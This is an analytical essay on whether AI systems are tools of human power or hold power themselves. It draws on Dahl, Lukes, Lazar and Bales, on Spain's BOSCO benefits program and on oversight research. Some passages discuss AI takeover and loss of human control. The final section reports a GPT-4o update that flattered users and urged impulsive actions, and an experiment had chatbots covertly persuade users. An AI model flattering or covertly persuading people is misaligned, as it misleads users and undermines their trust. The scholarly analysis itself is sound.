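# AI as an Instrument of Human Power or an Independent Holder of Power

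## The question and the meanings of power it depends on

Automated systems now help to decide who gets a loan, a visa or a welfare payment, what people see online, and where the police patrol. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) calls such systems "automatic authorities" in a paper of the same name. People use them to exercise power over others by settling much of what those people may know, what they may have and what options they will get. Lazar adds that some of these systems may exercise power themselves. Others hold that a machine, however capable, is only a means for the people behind it to exercise their power. The dispute draws on an older argument in political theory about what power is and who can have it. It ranges from single decisions in a benefits office to forecasts in which humanity loses its influence over the future.

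### A refused claim

Spain gives poor and otherwise vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills. A ministry program called BOSCO checks whether applicants qualify. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain*, a 2019 report from a group that follows automated decision-making, describes one kind of applicant the program got wrong. A widowed pensioner applies on the basis of low income. She earns slightly too much to pass the means test, but may still be entitled to the discount as a pensioner. BOSCO automatically rejected such claims. The discount was worth 85 euros a year to someone earning under 940 euros a month, and 137 euros to someone earning under 470.

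By the end of 2018 over half a million applications had failed, only some of them because of BOSCO. According to the legal scholar Jesús Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, thousands of eligible people lost out because of configuration errors. He also points out that BOSCO is too simple to count as an AI system under European law. That hardly matters for the present question. Lazar thinks most of the ethical and political issues arise with any automated computation, whatever the technique, and a simple program makes them easier to see.

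Who, then, has power over the pensioner?

The natural answer is that an official or a firm decided the pensioner's case, though it is not obvious which. The ministry owns the program, but the electricity companies issue the refusals, which Tahirí Moreno says they base on BOSCO's output. On this view, whoever set the program's rules decided her case before she applied.

Someone else might answer that the system has the power. The company only passed on a result, and the ministry did not mean to exclude people who qualify under the law. The program's output determined whether the pensioner got the discount. She had no chance to put her side before the refusal and could only complain to the consumer services afterwards.

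Perhaps nobody has the power. The government passed a law in 2009, a court ruling in 2016 led to tighter regulations, somebody turned the regulations into code, and the companies applied the results. Each party did a limited job, and none of them chose the refusal that resulted. *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes, 2012) takes its title from a similar scene in John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*. A tenant farmer threatens to shoot the driver who has come to bulldoze his house. The driver says that his orders come from the bank, and that the bank has orders from the East. The farmer asks whom he can shoot, and the driver says that there may be no one.

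The instrument view holds that any power exercised through an AI system belongs to the people who make, own, deploy or use it. The independent-holder view holds that some AI systems hold, or could come to hold, power that belongs to no human. The remaining possibility is that no one directs the process that determines the outcome, so neither a person nor a machine holds power over it. John Dewey had something like this in mind when he wrote in 1926 that the instrument becomes a master "not because it has a will but because man has not", a passage Lazar uses as an epigraph.

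The same division appears at the largest scale. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales mentions a group of humans using AI to seize power from everyone else, AI systems themselves taking over, and AI making the world too complex for humans to understand or steer.

### Power-to and power-over

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "power", which has at least two senses. Power-to is the capacity to bring about outcomes. Lazar's example is a person who cannot afford professional expertise but might now get it from a language model. That person would gain power-to, and nobody else would have to lose any. Power-over is the capacity to affect another party's conduct, options, interests or beliefs.

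The standard starting point for power-over is Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, an article of 1957. A man on a street corner who "commands" the traffic to keep to the right has no power over it, even though every driver keeps to the right. A policeman who sends the traffic down a side street does have power, because the drivers would otherwise have gone straight on. So A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl turned this into a measure:

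M = P(B responds | A acts) − P(B responds | A does not act)

Dahl gives the example of a student, Jones, who has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred. The amount of Dahl's power over Jones's holiday reading, M, is therefore 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. If A's action makes no difference, M is zero and A has no power.

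The measure does not depend on what A intends. If Dahl's son went swimming whenever his father asked him to stay home and mow the lawn, M would be negative, and Dahl was willing to call that a curious kind of power. By the same reasoning, the makers of a program could have power over people they never meant to affect.

Dahl also required that A's action come before B's response, which helps trace power to its source. He imagines a company whose president announces policies that everyone obeys, but every policy turns out to have come to the president from the head of sales. An investigator who applied the same check to the Spanish case would trace the electricity company's letter back to BOSCO's output, and then to the people who configured BOSCO. The two views disagree about whether the search should always end with people.

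Dahl's definition of power does not settle whether an AI can hold it. He restricted power to relations among human beings for a practical reason. He acknowledged that ordinary speech extends the word to other things, but thought that humans alone would give him enough to study. Those who hold that AI is only an instrument of human power need a better argument than this stipulation.

A more serious difficulty in applying Dahl to the pensioner is that BOSCO left her with less money but did not get her to do anything. Lazar's account is wider and covers her case. Suppose Alice wants Bob to hand over his firm's secrets. She can change his options by threatening to have his arm broken, or change his beliefs and desires by showing him evidence that disclosure would benefit society. If she simply breaks his arm, she also exercises power over him, because she makes his life go worse whatever he does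 next.

Peter Morriss, whose book *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* is the main defence of power as an ability, argues in *A response to Pamela Pansardi* that theorists should define power-over more narrowly than they tend to, and should find a richer vocabulary for the other ways in which people affect each other. He has a point, because if every effect on someone's interests counts as power, then power is everywhere and machines easily qualify as having it. *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* guards against this by defining agents' power over an outcome as the extent to which they can *voluntarily* determine whether it occurs. Much of the case for and against machine power depends on whether anything in a computer system counts as voluntary.

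### Holding power and exercising it

Dahl had the power to fail Jones all term but exercised it only when he made the threat. Lukes also distinguishes having power from exercising it. On his account, agents can have power that they never use. Their power can also have effects they do not intend, and those effects can come from a failure to act. If the ministry could have corrected BOSCO and did not, then on this account it had power over the pensioner even in the years when no official thought about her.

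Lukes adds that having power over something requires being able to act or not to act. An official whose position leaves only one possible course is passing on a constraint, and in that respect is powerless. Lukes concedes that people will disagree about when this is the case, and that the facts alone rarely settle it. The condition is also relevant to machines. Lazar asks whether a computing system could have done otherwise and whether anyone keeps effective control of it, meaning the practical ability to understand, direct, correct and stop it in time to change what it does.

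### Agents and structures

Some harms have social causes even though no one is to blame for them. *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young, 2003) describes Sandy, a single mother who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer has bought her building to turn it into condominiums, so she needs a new flat. Flats near the mall cost too much, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She spends her savings on a car so that she can live further out, and finds a small flat forty-five minutes from work. She then learns that she must deposit three months' rent, which she no longer has, and she may become homeless. Nobody has broken a rule or set out to hurt her. The normal actions of renters, lenders, developers, planners and many others have combined to put her in this situation.

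Hayward and Lukes disagree about whether people in housing cases like Sandy's are subject to power. Lukes applies the word only to identifiable agents who could have made a difference, such as a landlord who discriminates or an official who could change the zoning rules but does not. He calls the rest structure. Hayward objects that people also made this structure and can change it. She argues that a theory of power that excludes it leaves out much of what limits people's freedom. Lazar sides with Lukes on the terminology because other concepts can describe how structures affect people's prospects, but only "power" describes the relation between one agent and another.

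The choice affects how to phrase the claim that nobody controls an outcome. In Lukes's terms, no one has power over a person harmed by an undirected process, while in Hayward's she is subject to power even though no powerful person is behind it. They would agree about what happened to her. Agents' power and structural effects still need separate names, because otherwise "AI has power over us" could mean either that a system can do something to people or that people's use of many systems has results nobody chose.

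### Three ways of losing power

Bales distinguishes three losses that AI might bring to humans. *Domination* is subjection to illegitimate power-over. A basketball coach who decides the training and positions with the team's consent and for its good has legitimate power over the players, and so does not disempower them. Bales does not say exactly what makes power illegitimate, but suggests that it has to do with whether the holder could use it against people's interests or without regard to them. *Incapacitation* is the loss of one kind of power-to, the capacity to build a flourishing life with food, shelter, social ties and some meaning. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

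Each of these can occur without the others. Suppose the pensioner gets her discount every year from an official who can cancel it at any time without giving a reason. She lives well enough, and humans still run the country, but she is dominated, at least according to those who think an unused ability is sufficient. Sandy is losing the means to a decent life, although no single party in her story dominates her. Bales describes a case of disenfranchisement alone, in which humans keep most of Earth's resources and flourish undisturbed while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy and build a civilisation in which humans have no say. A person in that world could live well and be dominated by no one, even though humans no longer decide where civilisation goes.

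Disenfranchisement in Bales's sense happens to humanity as a whole, and to individuals only as members of it. A human dictator who ruled the world through obedient machines would therefore not disenfranchise humanity, because a human would still be deciding, even though nearly everyone would have lost their influence. That would be a concentration of power, a shift from many humans to a few, which Bales's term does not cover.

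### What depends on the answer

According to Lukes, Morriss argued that people need a concept of power partly for a practical reason, to know what others are able to do. In Brian Barry's example, the CIA needs to know whom to bribe. People who want protection from power need to know whom to restrain. The Madrid non-profit Civio treated the BOSCO program as the government's instrument, and in 2018 it asked the government for the source code and other documents. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) reports that it received enough information to show that design errors in the program denied the discount to people entitled to it. Seven years after the request, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to release the code, according to Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025). *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink,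 2026) reports that Civio is preparing requests about other public algorithms.

A court order of that kind works if officials can still change what the system does. If a system held power of its own, an order to its owners might accomplish little. If the outcome comes from a process no one directs, there may be no one a court could usefully order to act, and the remedy has to be a change in the rules everyone acts under.

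Morriss's answer also had a moral part, about whom to hold responsible. Lukes wants to keep power tied to agents largely for this reason, since powerful people like to blame "the system". His example is Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when the US defence secretary explained the slow federal response by saying that the constitution made state and local officials the first responders. An official who tells the pensioner that the computer refused her is making a similar excuse, unless the claim is true. Hayward warns that if only the blameworthy count as powerful, people who jointly keep a harmful arrangement going can deny responsibility for it, because none of them did anything wrong. She thinks they share a political responsibility to change it, whether or not anyone is at fault.

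The answer also determines whether some people must gain power when others lose it. On the instrument view, people who fall under the power of AI systems fall under the power of other people. If machines can hold power, or if nobody holds it, all humans might lose power together. Whether anyone has to lose also depends on the sense of "power", since Bales argues that power-over always involves a loser while power-to need not. Someone who fears that a few people will rule through AI has reason to spread control of it more widely, but that might not help if the fear is that everyone will lose control.

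## The claim that tools serve their users

Defenders of the instrument view usually start from ordinary tools. Someone can use a knife to peel an orange for a starving person or to murder an innocent one, and the choice is the holder's. Noam Chomsky reportedly said much the same about a hammer. The mathematician Hannah Fry extended the point to algorithms, noting that GPS began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps people deliver pizzas. Remarks like these make it easy to confuse the claim that tools contain no values with the claim that people hold all the power. Philosophers of technology have argued mostly about values, and their answers settle less about power than one might expect.

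### Are there values in a bridge?

The neutrality thesis holds that technological artifacts embody no values and that only their uses can be good or bad. An artifact, in this debate, is something people make on purpose to do a job, such as a bridge or a hammer. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, observes that many people take the thesis for granted but few philosophers argue for it. The clear exception is Joseph Pitt, in a 2014 article called "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". Pitt's argument has two premises:

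1. If artifacts embody values, it must be possible to identify those values empirically from the artifacts.
2. It is not possible to identify values empirically from artifacts.

Pitt concludes that artifacts do not embody values, and adds that if they do, it is only in the trivial sense that every human decision involves values.

To support premise 2, Pitt asks the reader to point to the value in the plans for an overpass. The height of the overpass is just a number, like the depth of the roadbed. The finished overpass contains bricks and pavement, but nobody can say what colour its values are or how much they weigh. People also see different things in the same object. A university president may see a football stadium as a symbol of prestige, while the players see it as a step towards a professional career, so it is unclear whose values the stadium would embody.

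In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller rejects both premises. Against premise 1, Miller objects that a value can be present without being recognised. For example, some cities put high bars between the seats of a bench so that homeless people cannot sleep there, and most passers-by never wonder what the bars are for. Against premise 2, Miller proposes a sufficient condition for an artifact to embody a value: its function is value-laden, it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and nothing else would reasonably justify those features. The condition is useful, but it would not settle the matter if a city replied that the bars help older people to stand up, because the bars would then have another justification.

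Miller also denies that the values in artifacts are trivial, because they can last much longer than the decisions that put them there. The builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to disabled people. Making it accessible now would require digging up much of the system and moving water, electricity and communications lines, which Miller considers practically impossible.

Heyndels agrees that the neutrality thesis is false but thinks that Miller's objections to it fail. A person with the right skills can identify things that are hard for others to notice. Most people could not tell from Twitter's code whether it boosts its owner's posts, but a programmer could. Miller also points out that a danger sign needs certain physical properties to keep drivers safe. Pitt could accept this and still say that the metal itself does not contain the value of safety and that people give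 the sign its meaning.

Heyndels thinks the real mistake is to treat artifacts as merely physical objects. Nobody can tell that a hammer is bad from its weight and shape alone, because that depends on what hammers are for. Researchers can find out what things are for. If historians show that the Nazis designed gas chambers for mass murder and used them for it, they have identified a moral purpose from evidence, and premise 2 is false. For Heyndels, an artifact's purpose depends on its later uses as well as its designer's intentions, so the value it embodies can change.

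This works better for some artifacts than for others. Heyndels and Miller discuss an HP camera that in 2009 tracked a white woman's face but not a black man's. Heyndels suggests that the camera goes against the value of fairness even if nobody meant it to. But the evidence about the gas chambers explains why they exist, while the evidence about the camera shows only that it had an unfair effect. Someone who believes that tools are neutral can admit the effect and still deny that the camera itself embodies any value.

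How much the critics need to prove depends on which version of the thesis they are attacking. Heyndels's strong version says that, necessarily, technological artifacts do not embody moral values. A single possible counterexample refutes it, and hammers can be as neutral as anyone likes. On a weak version, artifacts do embody values, but the values always conflict and cancel each other out. Heyndels doubts that such a calculation makes sense, but mostly leaves the weak version aside. The gas chambers seem to me<br>

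 a difficult case for it too, since it is hard to name a good value in them that could cancel the evil one.

### Winner's bridges and harvesters

Pitt's overpass comes from the best-known example in the field. Robert Moses, who built roads, parks and bridges in New York from the 1920s to the 1970s, put some two hundred low overpasses across the Long Island parkways, a few with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, first published in 1980, Winner (1986) argued that Moses wanted to keep out buses, which were twelve feet tall. White car owners could drive to Jones Beach, while poor and black New Yorkers, who normally used public transport, had trouble getting there.

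Winner relied on Moses's biographer, Robert Caro, for the bridge story. In 1999 Bernward Joerges disputed Caro's evidence, and Woolgar and Cooper questioned the story in the same year. Miller takes no side and treats it as true for the sake of argument. Heyndels points out that an imaginary bridge would work equally well as a counterexample to the strong version of the neutrality thesis, because that version is a claim about what is possible. That is correct, but Winner also wanted to show that people really do build politics into things, which requires real cases.

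In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed pneumatic moulding machines at his reaper factory in Chicago, at an estimated cost of $500,000, to destroy the union that skilled workers had organised there. The machines made worse castings than the old process and cost more to run, and the factory abandoned them after three years. By then unskilled workers using the machines had replaced the skilled workers, and the union was finished.

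The mechanical tomato harvester is a harder case because nobody planned its effects. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which cut the cost of harvesting by five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although total production rose. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Two people who studied the controversy concluded that the developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Winner blames a long-standing pattern in which agricultural research favoured big business, and he calls the harvester an embodiment of that order.

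Winner also considers a stronger claim, that some technologies require a particular form of authority whoever owns them. His clearest example is the atom bomb, which he thinks needs a rigid chain of command under any regime. Friedrich Engels made a similar claim about cotton mills in 1872. He argued that the steam engine would fix the hours of work even after a revolution, and he called a big factory's machinery "much more despotic than the small capitalists" who employed people. The workers in Engels's mill still take orders from the people in charge of operations, even though his description, taken literally, makes the machine a holder of power. The machinery limits how those people can organise the work, and they have power over the workers within those limits.

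### From "AI is a tool" to "its power is human power"

Someone can reject neutrality and keep the instrument view. McCormick's machines embodied hostility to a union, if any machine can, but the power they gave was entirely his. Similarly, the person sitting on the bench with bars is its user, but the power over homeless people belongs to the city that installed it. Heyndels rejects neutrality but still traces the values in artifacts to human intentions or to people's culpable failure to notice inequality.

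An artifact can also be neutral without being under anyone's control. A fire that a farmer lights to clear a field has no values in it, but if the wind changes, it may be impossible to put out. This is possible because neutrality concerns whether an artifact can be good or bad, while the instrument view concerns who can bring about or prevent an outcome.

Pitt moves between the two in saying that "machines don't make you do anything". Miller replies that they do, and gives the example of a workplace toilet with an uncomfortable seat, which gets employees back to work sooner. This is a good reply to Pitt, but it doesn't count against the instrument view, because the employer who chose the seat has the power.

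To get from "AI is a tool" to "all its power is human power", one needs a further premise:

1. AI systems are tools.
2. Whenever a tool affects what people can do, know or have, some person or group has effective control over that effect.
3. So any power exercised through an AI system belongs to some person or group.

The argument depends mainly on premise 2, but calling an AI system a tool does not show that somebody controls it, whichever way "tool" is defined. If a tool is anything people make for a purpose, then AI systems are plainly tools, but premise 2 needs evidence that somebody controls what a given system does. If a tool is by definition something people control, premise 2 is automatically true, but the same evidence is needed to show that AI systems are tools, as premise 1 claims.

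The subway is an example of how people can lose control of a technology without any machine acting on its own. Its designers once had the power to let disabled passengers in. If Miller is right that no one can now make the system accessible at a realistic cost, their decision still excludes people, but no living person has much power to reverse it. Moses's bridges are a milder case. Moses died in 1981, and if his overpasses still keep buses out, power over the passengers now lies with the officials who could raise the bridges, assuming they can.

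Restricting power to humans, as Dahl did, is one way to try to do without premise 2. But if a system got out of control, the restriction would only change how we described its effects, which would no longer count as anyone's power. *Do Humans and Machines Dream of Resistance?* uses Michel Foucault's distinction between capacity and power to argue that excluding non-humans from power relations is itself an exercise of power. That is a reason to be suspicious of the restriction, but it doesn't show that the restriction is wrong, since people can benefit from a true belief.

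In a June 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen, a cofounder of the venture capital firm a16z, stated premise 2 almost word for word when he wrote that AI is "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". He discussed the essay that month in a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), which a16z released again in January 2026. But ownership and control are separate matters. The Spanish ministry owned BOSCO, and ownership alone did not ensure that the program followed the law. The comparison with other technologies also gives the premise little support, because the developers of the tomato harvester did not choose what it did to small growers.

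### Four positions on values and control

*Beyond control* (Hipólito and Podosky, 2025) separates the question of whether people can control AI from the question of whether AI is value-free or value-laden. Combining the answers gives four positions.

| | AI is value-free | AI is value-laden |
|---|---|---|
| **People can control it** | *Value-free instrumentalism*: AI is a means to whatever ends people choose. | *Value-laden critical theory*: AI carries values, and people can change which ones. |
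| **People cannot control it** | *Determinism*: AI develops by its own laws, and society adapts. | *Substantialism*: AI brings a way of life with it, whatever people use it for. |

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg had drawn nearly the same chart for technology in general. In *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, a lecture to students in Japan, Feenberg (2003) used Japanese history to illustrate the positions that treat technology as value-free. The Meiji government took the instrumentalist view that imported Western technology would serve Eastern goals. The technology soon seemed to be undermining the values it was supposed to serve, as determinists would expect. Feenberg thought it was still unclear which position Japan's experience supported.

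Feenberg compares money with religion to explain the positions that treat technology as value-laden. Money seems to serve any way of life, whereas a religion commits people to a particular one. Those Feenberg calls substantivists think that technology is more like religion, and that a society that adopts it ends up devoted to efficiency and power. Feenberg sides with critical theory. On this view, guns are not neutral, because a country full of them is a different social world from a country without them, but a legislature can decide which of these worlds people live in.

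Hipólito and Podosky also choose critical theory. They think social and cultural relations of power make AI seem out of control when it isn't. If AI does pose an existential danger, they say, it comes from people who control it and whose motives may not match the public interest. Their position is a form of the instrument view that does not assume technology is neutral. It is more plausible than Andreessen's version, since it can explain why a system that somebody controls may still harm the people who use it.

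The chart does not distinguish a machine that holds power from a process that nobody directs, because both fall under "people cannot control it". Feenberg's determinists believe that inventors and engineers follow laws of development they did not choose, not that machines decide anything. The chart also does not separate control of individual systems from control of the development of technology as a whole. Feenberg asks about the second kind, whether people can decide the next step in that development. A company might be able to switch off any of its own systems while no company or government could change the general direction, and the chart has no place for that combination.

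### Harari and Margaryan

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has made the best-known public case against calling AI a tool. He said at Davos on 22 January 2026 that AI "is not just another tool. It is an agent", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He compared AI to a knife that can decide by itself whether to cut salad or commit murder, a choice that the user makes with an ordinary knife.

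Harari's most careful argument concerns companies. The law already treats corporations as persons, and in some countries rivers and gods too, but humans have always made the decisions on their behalf. He expects that AI systems will soon be able to manage a bank account, file a lawsuit and run a corporation with no executives, shareholders or trustees. If he is right, someone investigating a company's decision might not find a person who made it.

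Harari also told a story, which he calls part myth and part history, about a British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak, and took it over. Harari said leaders understand this risk with mercenaries but not with AI.

Harari had said much the same earlier on *The Daily Show*, and Margaryan called the view erroneous in *AI is not an agent* (August 2025). Margaryan defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention, and can regulate and reflect on what it does. Machines cannot currently do this. Margaryan adds, following Thomas Fuchs, that when people talk of machines taking over human agency, they are describing a transfer of agency to those who design and control the machines.

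Harari's Davos speech does not address that last point, and in places it supports Margaryan. He predicted that AI "immigrants" would probably be loyal to a corporation or government in China or the United States. A loyal system is an instrument of whoever it is loyal to. To show that AI could hold power of its own, Harari would have to explain when that loyalty ends, as it did with the mercenaries. He also says that AIs have no mind, yet the mercenaries took Britain because they formed a plan. He never says what makes a decision the system's own. Acting without human approval is not enough, since a thermostat does this when it turns on the heating and nobody thinks it has taken power from the householder.

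Margaryan does not address the worry that a system without forethought or intention might still do things that no one can stop. Margaryan's advice that AI "should remain firmly under human control" would be unnecessary if tools stayed under control by nature. Margaryan also gives a sensible warning against becoming too dependent on AI tools and the logic built into them, and so concedes that a tool can reduce the autonomy of the people using it.

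If Margaryan is right that no AI system is an agent, and only agents can hold power, then AI systems hold none. That would not show that people control what the systems do. If Harari is right that AI systems make decisions, then the user no longer makes every choice, but the owner may still be able to overrule the system or shut it down.

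## When an AI system would hold power itself

Making decisions, then, is not enough to give a system power. Lazar offers a rough test for when a system, or anyone else, has it. A very likely has power over B if:

1. A can substantially affect B,
2. A could do otherwise, and
3. A is not under the effective control of some other agent.

Lazar presents these conditions as jointly sufficient, or nearly so, but does not say that each is necessary. A system that fails one might therefore still have some power.

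Under this test, a program that only applies rules people wrote in advance may be just a tool, and the people who installed it have the power. If a system's behaviour comes from its own learning, and it works too fast and on too large a scale for its makers to control, Lazar thinks the system itself may be exercising power.

### A substantial effect

The degree of A's power over B depends on how large and how reliable A's effects on B are. Deciding whether B lives is a far higher degree of power than deciding which advertisements B sees. The scope of A's power is the share of B's life that A can influence. Lazar also considers concentration, which concerns how many people A has power over. A system that moved every voter in an evenly divided country by a fraction of a per cent would have almost no power over any one of them, but it might decide the election.

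Researchers can measure such effects much as Dahl's formula suggests, by comparing people who use a system with similar people who don't. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against their user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. That would be about one percentage point in a hypothetical vote on the policy, an estimate too uncertain to rule out no effect. A single conversation at the end, in which a chatbot openly argued against other participants, moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

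Velez and colleagues think the difference is largely due to opportunity. Four in ten people given a secretly instructed chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to bring it up. If power is a capacity, the larger figure measures a chatbot's power over people who will sit through an argument with it, while the smaller one measures its power in ordinary use. Both figures concern attitudes, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour too.

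The first condition fails to identify where an effect starts. In the experiment, the researchers chose which way each chatbot would push. BOSCO's output affected the pensioner only because the electricity company treated it as final.

Some supporters of the independent-holder view think this kind of deference makes a system an actor. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that an entity functions as an actor when others must organise their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass or override it. It adds that people came to treat corporations as actors for similar practical reasons, without thinking that corporations had souls. By this standard BOSCO was an actor, at least for the pensioner. But the standard mainly describes the position of the people affected. The pensioner would have been equally stuck if a minister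 had personally written every refusal and sent it through the program.

### The ability to do otherwise

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) argues that they could. On his account, a system has free will if it acts on goals and beliefs, has more than one course of action open to it, and controls what it does, meaning that its goals and beliefs make the difference to its actions. Taken literally, the second condition might exclude all ordinary software, because the same code with the same inputs and random numbers gives the same output. But as List points out, people's choices may also follow from earlier causes, and judges don't ask whether a defendant could have broken the laws of nature. His test is whether there are good explanatory reasons to view the system as an agent that chooses.

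This does not require randomness. A benefits program whose answers depended on a coin toss could have given the pensioner a different answer, but nobody would say the program had chosen its answer.

Martin Luther allegedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church. List thinks Luther could have renounced it, but only by abandoning his values, which he was unwilling to do. A chatbot that turns down a request because of values it acquired in training might be in a similar position. BOSCO is more like the official Lukes describes, whose post allows only one course of action.

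One way to check whether a system is an agent is to change what its action leads to and see whether its behaviour changes. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that switching it on cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on in cold weather. *Discovering Agents* (2022) concludes from such cases that an existing thermostat is not an agent, although the thermostat together with its designers is one, since they would have built it differently if they had known about the change. The paper treats most systems trained by trial and error in the same way. The training process counts as an agent because it adapts, but the finished system generally does not, because its behaviour is fixed by then.

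That is awkward for Lazar, who takes learning as a sign that a system's behaviour is its own. If the learning happened during training, the thing that adapts includes the company that ran the training. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that whether something is an agent depends on where one draws its boundary and what one takes its goal to be. Chatbots are harder to classify than thermostats because, although their developers fix the underlying model before release, a chatbot that learns mid-conversation that the user is a child can change its answers at once. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that a thermostat is not an agent because it lacks a similar ability, revision, and can only compare the temperature with its setting.

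Defenders of the instrument view can object that AI systems get their goals from outside. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) makes this point and adds that ChatGPT's answers vary because its developers deliberately included random parameters. The point about randomness is correct, and List could accept it. The point about goals is weaker, because people don't choose their upbringing either. List notes that if free will required control over everything that shaped one's character, nobody would have it. A developer can still rewrite a system's goals far more precisely than any parent can rewrite a child's, but that is a reason to think that the developer controls the system, which is the subject of the third condition.

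*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* raises a different objection, citing evidence that people ascribe free will to a robot only if they presume it is conscious. This matters more for deciding whom to blame than for deciding whether a system holds power, because a system that picks one supplier over another affects both suppliers whether or not it is conscious.

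Some philosophers would say that the test leaves out intention. John Searle's motto is "no intentionality, no exercise of power", and *Mindless Scrolls* (Kőszeghy 2024) defends a version of it on which exercising power means getting others to do what one wants. On this view, a careless smoker whose cigarette starts a wildfire does not exercise power over the neighbours who run to save their houses. Kőszeghy leaves open whether an algorithm could have the wants this requires. Lazar replies that a system can exercise power without being a moral agent, let alone sentient or conscious. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only a conscious being can want something. It does not show that a system with no goals at all can exercise power, which is a reason to read the second condition as List would.

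### Effective control

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four things a person needs to oversee a system effectively. The person must have a way to prevent the harm, know when to use it, and want to prevent the harm. They must also be able to carry it through, which can fail when the work is as uneventful as watching a fleet of driverless cars, because anyone's mind would wander.

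Good oversight requires an owner who understands what an AI system is doing, can change it, and cares about what it does. But an owner who doesn't care still has as much power over the system as a conscientious one, provided they understand what it is doing and could change it in an afternoon.

An organisation could check the rest by planting known errors in the system's output, counting how many the overseers catch, and timing how long they take to correct them. Both results are matters of degree, so there is no natural point at which control begins. An overseer who catches nine errors in ten within a minute has a lot of control over a system that drafts letters, but perhaps very little over one that trades shares.

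Different people may also control different things. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital in which a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, a designer watches for a gradual decline in accuracy and retrains the model, and a compliance officer can order retraining. Such a hospital might control individual reports very well and still miss the decline completely. The paper also warns that bad arrangements create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so.

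A serious objection to the third condition is that people under someone else's control often have power. A bank manager has power over a loan applicant even though head office can overrule the manager's decision or dismiss the manager. The example does not refute the test, because Lazar offers only sufficient conditions. But it does mean that a developer's control over a system is not enough to show that the system has no power.

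### Five cases

The table applies the test to five systems. The purchasing agent is hypothetical. A firm has given it a budget, targets for cost and quality, and permission to choose suppliers and place orders.

| System | Can it substantially affect people? | Could it do otherwise? | Does someone else have effective control? | Deciding condition and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Slightly | No, it only compares the temperature with a setting | Yes, the householder | Second: the householder has the power |
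| Fixed rule-based benefits program | Yes, it can cost people money they need | No, it applies written rules | Sometimes only on paper | Second: any power belongs to people who could change the rules or overrule the result |
| Recommender that learns from its users | Little for each user, perhaps a lot across a population | To some extent, it selects items that serve a target | The owner controls the target, but hardly any single selection | Third: mostly the owner |
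| Chatbot | A lot in some conversations, little in most | Plausibly | The developer controls its general behaviour, sometimes late | Third: shared |
| Agent running a firm's purchasing | Yes, suppliers can lose their business | Yes, within its budget and targets | Only if someone can review its choices in time | Third: the system has power where nobody can |

The benefits program shows why the second condition is needed. BOSCO affected people badly and nobody corrected it for years, so it would come close to having power under the other two conditions alone, but it had no options. If nobody could have corrected it, then nobody would have had power over the result.

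Lazar's own examples suggest that the owner of a recommender system holds the power, rather than the system itself. A decision by Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk to adjust a feed affects millions or even billions of people. Lazar adds that researchers inside Meta had long recognised that ranking posts by user engagement does harm. So the company knew enough to change what the system optimised for, even if nobody there could have said why a particular user saw a particular post.

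Suppose the purchasing agent drops a small supplier, which loses half its sales. If a manager sees the proposal beforehand, understands the reason and has a week to reject it, the agent is an instrument. If the manager sees only a monthly total for thousands of orders, the agent has power over that supplier, even though the firm could replace the agent tomorrow. The first arrangement can turn into the second as managers delegate more. The manager keeps some power in both, because the firm could still adopt a rule that protects small suppliers.

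### Is an off switch enough?

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, flatter users, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Among other changes, the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI had no release test specifically for flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, so the company released it. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

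OpenAI could have withdrawn the update at any point, but for the first few days this protected nobody because the people who could withdraw it didn't realise that they should.

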